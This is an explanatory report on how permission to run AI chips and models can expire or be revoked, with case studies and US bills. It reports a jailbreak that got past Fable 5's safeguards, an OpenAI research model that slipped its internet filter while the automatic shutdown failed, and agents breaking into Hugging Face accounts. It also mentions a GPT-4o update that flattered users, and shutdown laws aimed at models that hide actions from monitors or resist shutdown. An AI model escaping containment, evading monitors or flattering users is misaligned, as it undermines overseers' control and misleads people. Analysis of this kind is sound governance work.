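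A chip can enforce only rules that someone can state precisely. It can count operations but can't judge whether a model is safe. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, therefore has the chip meter use and enforce a cap offline, while people decide whether the system has caused harm and whether to sign another licence. Each licence names a model and sets a computing budget and a time window.

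### Outages and stockpiles

If the link between the chips and the regulator fails, every chip stops when its licence runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But a block that loses power restarts with an allowance of zero, however many days it had left. A storm that cut both power and communications could leave licensed chips unusable until somebody restored the link or delivered new licences.

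The firmware design copes better because the owner can keep spare licences. But those spares would also let the owner keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing licences. With one weekly licence in use and eight in reserve, the chip could run for up to nine more weeks. Petrie proposes requiring signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier licences before the owner can get more.

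With the embedded design, an owner can't save licences for later requests, because each licence is tied to a number that the block has just produced. The owner might still build up a large allowance by requesting several licences in quick succession, unless the regulator limits how many it signs. In either design, permission effectively lasts for all the running time the owner has accumulated, which may be much longer than the term of one licence.

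### Who holds the signing keys

As with heartbeats, anyone who steals the signing key can issue unlimited licences until the chips stop accepting that key. In the firmware design, the manufacturer can publish an update with a new key, but an owner who benefits from the stolen one can refuse to install the update. In the embedded design, nobody can replace the public key because it is part of the circuit. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage.

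Losing the key is also dangerous, because the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places. *Resourced Authority* calls custody of the key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail" and treats whoever holds the key as the real governing authority.

Several parties could share the power to sign. Petrie's 2024 paper mentions requiring signatures from two-thirds of approved regulators, and Petrie and colleagues consider arrangements that range from needing any one government's signature to needing every government's. The choice affects both the refusal rate *s* and the risk of accidental lapses. Suppose three regulators act independently, and each has an even chance of refusing a renewal it ought to refuse and is unreachable 1% of the time.

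| Signatures required | Bad renewal refused | Good renewal blocked by outages |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 12.5% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 50% | 0.03% |
| All three | 87.5% | 3% |

In this invented example, requiring two of the three signatures keeps the refusal rate the same as with a single regulator, but a thief needs two keys and outages matter much less. Requiring all three catches more bad renewals and gives each regulator a veto. Real governments wouldn't act independently. Allies might follow one another's decisions, and a rival might refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to safety. If one signature is enough, a government can keep licensing its own companies even if the others object.

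### What engineers have built

These designs are mostly unbuilt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no functional prototypes. It also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that widespread use would take another four years. Some parts exist, such as the H100's counters for calculations and memory traffic. But the review found no published work on how much a chip would slow down if a second processor had to handle all its traffic.

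The reference list of *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) includes circuit code for the security blocks, published by Petrie and Peter Drotos. The code is a step towards a chip, but it can't show how well the blocks would withstand a physical attack.

Ma and Forzani of Princeton studied how to slow a chip instead of stopping it. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted its L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the main calculations for reading a prompt by 80%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly slowed text generation by about the same amount. The changes took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second, and would need little extra circuitry.

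Slowing a chip does less harm than halting it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. But an owner whose chips lose 80% of their speed could still process about the same number of requests by using five times as many. The Princeton design also needs a trigger. Ma and Forzani suggest either circuits that detect dangerous behaviour, which would require advances in understanding how models work, or a signed command from outside. They acknowledge that an adversary may try to block such a command. A designer could avoid that problem by making the chip slow down in stages after its licence expires, which would also leave time for a late renewal to arrive.

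### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, but Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

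A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a post rejecting backdoors and kill switches. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government plan from the 1990s for encryption devices that officials could unlock. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber did not object to features such as remote wiping on a phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

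With an offline licence, there is no "stop" command for a hacker to send, and the chip doesn't have to report what it is doing. Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work or leak data, and Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open to inspection. A hacker could still do great harm by destroying the signing keys or cutting off the supply of licences.

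The political objection is harder to answer. A country whose chips need a weekly signature from Washington depends on Washington, however good the cryptography is. Petrie and colleagues accept that whoever sets the rules could cheaply gain great power over how people use the chips. They considered building in permanent limits on future rules, but found this technically difficult and doubted that rule-makers would agree to bind themselves. For buyers who won't accept that risk, they suggest chips that can prove what they have done but can't receive forced updates, and so would have no remote off-switch.

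Petrie answers that licensing might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. That would be a strong incentive if those customers accepted chips that need a licence. China's reaction to the H20, which Nvidia says had no off-switch, suggests that they might not.

The technology's feasibility is also disputed, though so far the argument is about tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the rules, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond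 to requests for comment. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

### The bills before Congress

Three chip bills were close to passing in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed them for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them. Congress had not yet voted on the combined bill.

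The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory checks. According to Newsroom America, the draft allows facility inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips. This would help officials detect smuggled chips, the first step in revocation, but they still couldn't switch those chips off. At a hearing on the day Scott gave his approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were bringing computers with the company's chips into China.

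The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also cover Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block an export licence, and the licence would stand if Congress did nothing.

The MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips, would give allied countries 150 days to align their controls with those of the US. Companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing. If a machine needs regular maintenance, whoever grants permission to service it keeps some control after the sale, much as they would with a chip that needed regular licences. As Faisal describes them, none of the three bills requires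 chips to stop working without a current licence.

### From standing permission to yearly approval

Exporters need legal permission to ship advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security normally issues export licences for four years. When a licence expires, the exporter must stop shipping under it, but chips that have already arrived keep working because running them doesn't currently require permission. Expiry has more effect on a chip factory, which needs replacement equipment and parts for as long as it operates.

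Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, both have large factories in China. Until the end of 2025 they had standing authorisations that let suppliers send the factories approved US equipment without a licence for each order. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it would revoke these authorisations after 120 days. It called them a "Biden-era loophole" and replaced the permanent authorisations with annual licences that limit quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department would let the factories keep operating but did not intend to license upgrades or expansion.

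Unlike most US licences, the yearly licence doesn't stay in force while an agency considers its renewal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export licensing from section 558(c). If officials haven't approved the next year's shipments by 31 December, the suppliers have to stop sending whatever the old licence covered.

Undecided licence applications have already held up SK Hynix, which wanted more American equipment for its factory in Dalian, where part of a building completed in 2023 is still empty. Its US subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to invest about $45 billion in two factories in New York if Washington approved the equipment. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August and kept revising the applications, but the department neither granted nor formally refused the licences.

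Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A source also blamed falling demand for flash memory, so the delay probably wasn't the only cause. But because the company needed permission, officials could block the Dalian expansion without having to justify a refusal.

The officials had a reason to hesitate, since more equipment could increase China's chipmaking capacity. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that such controls put heavy costs on the companies whose investment Washington wants. China's state-run *Global Times* used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

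Holders can also respond to uncertain renewals by buying early. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are spending more on equipment for their Chinese flash-memory factories through 2027, while future access to Western tools becomes less predictable. If uncertainty is part of the reason, this is the legal equivalent of stockpiling chip licences. The quantity limits in the annual approvals help to contain such early buying.

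The approvals for 2027 were still unsettled in early December 2026. According to Kwon's October report for the Korean news site iNews24, *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구* (2026), SK Hynix had received its 2026 licence for Dalian in December 2025 but had not received one for 2027. In early November the company was still negotiating the 2027 licence for equipment to maintain the factory, separately from its request to expand. Since then, neither the US government nor either company appears to have announced a 2027 approval for SK Hynix or Samsung. Washington could still approve the licences, since the previous year's decision also came in December, but the end date was only a few weeks away for both companies.

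## What happened when AI systems lost permission

Withdrawing an AI system that people already use can take effect within hours, whereas withholding next year's equipment licence affects a chip factory gradually. There have now been enough AI withdrawals to compare.

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped one of its training runs after the model reached the internet.

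| Case | Detection | Decision | Shutdown | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Regulator had the full video 11 days after the crash | 11 more days | Same day | Cruise never resumed driverless service in California |
| GPT-4o | No fault alleged | OpenAI's own choice | Same day | Back for paying users within days, removed again in February 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Within two days of release | About a day | Under five hours | Access returned between 26 June and 1 July |
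| OpenAI training run | Alert within 15 minutes | A person acknowledged it 3 minutes later | About two and a half hours | OpenAI abandoned the run |

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials hadn't objected. Anthropic hadn't needed a licence, so the government couldn't withdraw permission by revoking one.

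Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They told Anthropic promptly, but *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the workaround partly by chance. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

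On Friday 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic left the models up. The formal order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

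The news site The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the letter instead. Axios's timing is more likely, because Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls. If Axios is right, Anthropic let an informal deadline pass, then took less than five hours to obey a legal order that threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. None of the published accounts mentions an end date. The models had been available by default, but after the letter they stayed off unless officials acted.

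### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered foreign residents of the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off everyone, including the Americans the order didn't cover.

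A withdrawal can be only as narrow as the enforcement point's checks allow. Anthropic's servers could tell accounts apart, but they could not tell an American from a Canadian. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. That request named a customer, which the servers could block without affecting anyone else.

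The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. These controls would make a similar order less disruptive, but would probably require collecting identity documents from very many people.

### Whether the evidence justified the order

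Officials thought the bypass exposed dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were less capable than Mythos, and that any model that matched it would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its defences first.

Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later disclosed that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some reports identified it as South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable's release. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would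 never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic replied that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

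Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it consulted, and the government didn't publish its own, though outsiders with access to the other models can check Anthropic's comparison. If the comparison is right, the order removed Fable but left the ability that prompted the order available in other models. But the government's wider worry doesn't depend on Amazon's report. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

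Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports criticism of both sides. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" and found it hard to reconcile with the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for promoting its product as a weapon.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The Commerce Department regularly uses it to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence to supply particular customers. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".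 He argued that the law wasn't written for public models that people use over the internet, and that courts have treated published code as protected speech.

If the 2018 Act was the basis for the controls, section 558(c) didn't apply, so Anthropic had no right under that section to written notice or a chance to comply. Anthropic complied and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, which left the legal questions open.

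The weakest part of the process was the officials' decision to withdraw permission. Amazon found the bypass quickly and Anthropic cut off access within hours, but officials acted on a disputed finding, without a published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify blocking a model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set by statute. Members of Congress have since drafted bills on the subject.

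### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos came back before Fable despite having fewer safeguards. Its users were a short list of known organisations, which officials could approve by name.

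The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for that service to restore it.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

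Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for testing and faster reports of serious jailbreaks.

An executive order of 2 June had made early government access voluntary, but the action against Anthropic gave every developer a strong reason to grant it. One person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to depend less on American AI.

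As a result, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A regulator could make its future decisions easier to predict by publishing a threshold on such a scale before it has to judge a particular company, though it would need its own testers to avoid relying on the developer's scores.

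### Cruise and the missing footage

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met state officials the day after the crash. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car then moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise could keep operating driverless cars for the 22 days between the crash and the suspension.

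A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that the company's staff had meant to show regulators the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that the staff had failed to point out the dragging. The main weakness was in detection, because the regulator depended on Cruise for the facts and initially had to judge the car's safety without the most important evidence. The decision also seems to have been slow, since the suspension came 11 days after the regulator received the full video, although officials also had to establish whether Cruise had misled them.

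The suspension took effect almost as soon as the California DMV decided on it. PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM "Misrepresented" The Autonomous Cars' Safety* (2023) reports that Cruise posted that it had learned of the suspension at 10:30 a.m. and would pause its driverless cars in San Francisco. The state could enforce the order physically, because police could impound any car that kept operating. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but the DMV specified that a request would not delay the suspension. DigiCert's customer, by contrast, had delayed the revocation of its web certificates by going to court.

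The suspension had no set length. The California DMV never sets one, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The order required Cruise to show that it had corrected the faults before it could resume. Within three days Cruise had stopped its driverless cars everywhere, saying it wanted to earn back public trust, according to Hull and Welch's *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

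### Why GPT-4o came back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu the same day, without warning. GPT-4o kept running, and outside developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, but ChatGPT users had lost permission to choose it.

Many users protested the removal of GPT-4o. Some had built their work around it, and others missed its warmer manner. Within a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

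In August, OpenAI could remove GPT-4o in a day but couldn't make the removal last. It had not said that the model was dangerous, so it could bring it back without explaining why a risk had become acceptable. If there had been a safety reason, customers might have objected just as strongly, as the parents of boys taking Translarna did. OpenAI's second attempt came after most people had moved to newer models, so far fewer were left to object.

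A withdrawal is also easier if people can go back to something familiar. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later the company began restoring the previous version. Nobody lost access to GPT-4o, and the reversal met little resistance.

### Retirement dates

Providers of hosted models usually announce when a version will stop working. For a customer this is a form of expiry, because requests fail after that date unless the provider extends it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, which it retired from general use on 5 January 2026. OpenAI gave three months' notice for a preview of GPT-4.5 and shut it off in its API as planned in July 2025.

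Companies have sometimes postponed or partly reversed a model's retirement. OpenAI planned to retire the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that September, but postponed this until at least June 2024 because developers needed more time. In March 2023 it gave users of Codex, an early programming model, about three days' notice that it would shut the model down. Researchers complained that they would no longer be able to reproduce published experiments, and OpenAI kept the model available to some of them. Anthropic retired Opus 3 but later made it available again to paying users of its chat app.

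These examples suggest that providers are more likely to relent when the notice is short or when customers can't get the same thing elsewhere, but there are too few to show how often providers keep to their dates. They are also weak evidence about safety, because providers mostly retire models to free up computing power for newer ones. A provider can extend one of these dates whenever it likes, so the date binds only its customers. A regulator's end date would have to bind the provider as well.

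Model retirements still help estimate how much time a planned withdrawal needs. Many customers can switch models in two to six months, whereas Fable's users had a few hours. An emergency order can't come with months of notice, so its effects depend on whether a substitute is ready. Fable's users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online throughout June.

### A training run that did not stop

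OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that revocation can fail even when one company grants the permission, runs the model and owns the servers. In July, its agents broke into accounts while attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

It also adopted a new rule for serious alerts, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If monitoring software finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

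On 20 September a research model was answering questions with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot through it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

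Detection worked, and the automatic shutdown shows that OpenAI had already decided such a run should stop. But delivery failed, and the human backup was slow. The acknowledgement showed only that the warning had arrived, like those in Liu, Yu and Zhang's experiment with cloud gateways.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, with no end date. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conditions for ending the pause, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further against attack. The affected model will not resume training, and OpenAI plans to start a new run with better alignment measures. The conditions were clearer than those in the June order on Anthropic, but OpenAI itself would decide when it had met them.

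### Stopping output within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described a central system for tracking and stopping its research jobs, in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署AI"控制室"*, explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they can raise an alert or pause the job directly.
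2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identity number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks the model to produce output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The 35-second delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking Control Room for every request, so a job can briefly keep using a permission after somebody revokes it. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

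If Control Room breaks, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This makes it stronger than the revocation checks in web browsers, which an attacker could defeat by blocking the reply. A model that disabled Control Room would also stop itself, provided it couldn't forge permission or reach the hardware another way. Refusing all requests during an outage is easier to accept here than in a hospital, because the outage mainly delays research.

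In September the run continued for roughly 9,000 seconds after the alert. A 35-second limit would cut that time by a factor of more than 250 if the new system works as described, but an agent making 100 calls a second could still make 3,500 calls before it stopped. Refusing further output also doesn't cancel an action that the model has already handed to another computer, such as the queued message in Zhu and Wang's example. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring software decides to stop the job.

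Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others. OpenAI's public services have separate ways to take a model offline. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes something closer to renewal, in which a developer would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a company enforced this at set points in a run, training would stop at each one unless somebody justified continuing. The company would still judge its own safety documents, much as US agencies authorised their own computer systems.

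### Weights that people have already downloaded

Anthropic could cut off Fable's users in an evening because every request went through servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A publisher cannot cut off users of a downloaded model this way, because their computers can run the weights without contacting the publisher.

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. This stopped downloads only from Microsoft's own page. People had already downloaded copies, and some reposted them elsewhere. Meta had the same problem in 2023, when someone leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model a week or so after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

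An end date works no better. A publisher can put one in the licence and sue a company that keeps using the weights after that date, but the file still works. The publisher could also supply software that checks the date, but the user can change the computer's clock, remove the check or run the weights with other software. Neither design can stop people from using the weights unless the hardware is built to run them only with a current licence.

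A withdrawal can still reduce use. Sites that host models can remove their copies, which makes new downloads harder. The largest models need several expensive chips, so many people rent access from a cloud company, which a government can order to stop providing it. Large businesses may also comply for fear of penalties. These measures are least effective against someone who already has the weights, the chips and a reason to ignore the order.

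The limit also affects decisions about hosted models. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that Anthropic says could reproduce Fable's exploit demonstration. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, has published the weights of many of its models. Withdrawing a hosted model inconveniences law-abiding users more than attackers once people can download a model with the same ability. An order against a hosted model protects people only while the model can do something dangerous that downloadable models can't. For a model released as weights, the last effective chance to refuse permission is before publication.

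## Writing expiry and revocation into AI law

A statute can settle in advance who has to act when officials are slow, divided or afraid of blame. The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 had no known end date, so the models stayed off until officials lifted it. Several bills now before Congress would govern such orders. The first thing to check in each clause is whether the permission to run the model or the restriction on it ends if nobody acts.

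### Orders that lapse after 45 and 90 days

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed procedure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that the bill went to committee on 23 July. Lori Trahan, one of the Democratic sponsors, has since put forward a revised version, but the time limits below come from the July text.

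The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An order can cover the whole model, one group of users or one kind of use. It works as follows:

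1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary finds that the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
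4. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, while the provisional one is still in force. The final order lasts 90 days.
5. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Without a renewal, a restriction can therefore last at most 135 days. If officials do nothing at any of these stages, the restriction lapses and the model becomes available again. The secretary must lift an order early once the developer meets the order's conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. At the hearing, the department has to justify the order, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is safe.

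### Two gaps in the July text

The deadlines leave officials little time. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the department decides on day 40, the last day allowed, the secretary has five days to issue a final order. After day 45 the provisional order is no longer in force, so the secretary can't issue a final one, and can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds. A missed deadline could therefore allow a dangerous model to return, and the government would need new evidence to stop it again. A single short extension, which only a court could grant, would reduce this risk without giving officials an easy way to prolong a weak order.

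The other gap disadvantages the developer, because no court may review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except to hear a constitutional claim. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no court rules on whether the evidence supported it. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of that length would have ended without review. Congress would get a copy within three days, but the secretary only has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

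The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office stresses that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other route. That would prevent a repeat of the June order if officials cited catastrophic risk as the reason. But an official who cited foreign policy or a trade dispute might still be able to use export controls.

The commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* makes a different criticism, that officials could see a lot but "still only act on large events". Developers would have to report four kinds of serious incident within 72 hours, three of which need not involve any harm, but officials could issue an order only if a disaster were possible. This leaves a gap for a model that does moderate damage to many people. The gap is smaller than it looks for severe risks, because the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is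 "present or impending", so officials wouldn't have to show that the disaster itself was close. A company could fairly complain that the word "imminent" then limits officials very little.

### A yearly filing that nobody can refuse

One permission in the FRONTIER Act does expire. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every year. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about safety, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it. The refusal rate *s* defined earlier is therefore zero, so the yearly renewal keeps a register up to date but can't remove a dangerous model.

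The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent $1 billion. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day.

The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private organisation to check their safety and report on them at least every six months. After a bad report, the developer has to produce a plan to correct the faults, but the report doesn't itself stop the model. If the reviewer finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary then has to decide whether to issue an order. These reviews improve detection, but permission to run the model continues until somebody revokes it.

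A drafter who wanted the permission itself to expire could make the yearly statement depend on a favourable report, no more than six months old, from the reviewer. A developer without one would lose its authority to operate. The reviewer could then block renewal for the company that pays it. This conflict of interest is a serious weakness, since certificate authorities were also reluctant to cut off paying customers. An agency could reduce the conflict by assigning reviewers itself.

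### An order with no end date

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, has the opposite default. It would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict a model or shut it down after certain incidents. These include conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, and interference with a shutdown instruction. The bill sets no end date for the order and no conditions for lifting it.

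The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the bill treats the request as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. It doesn't have to wait for a second order, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, so it can get before a judge sooner.

A company that needs four months to retrain the model and remove the fault would miss both deadlines, and the bill contains no procedure for petitioning again on new facts. The company would then depend on the secretary's willingness to lift the order, or on a lawsuit under more general law. A right to petition again after any substantial repair would solve this without weakening the initial shutdown.

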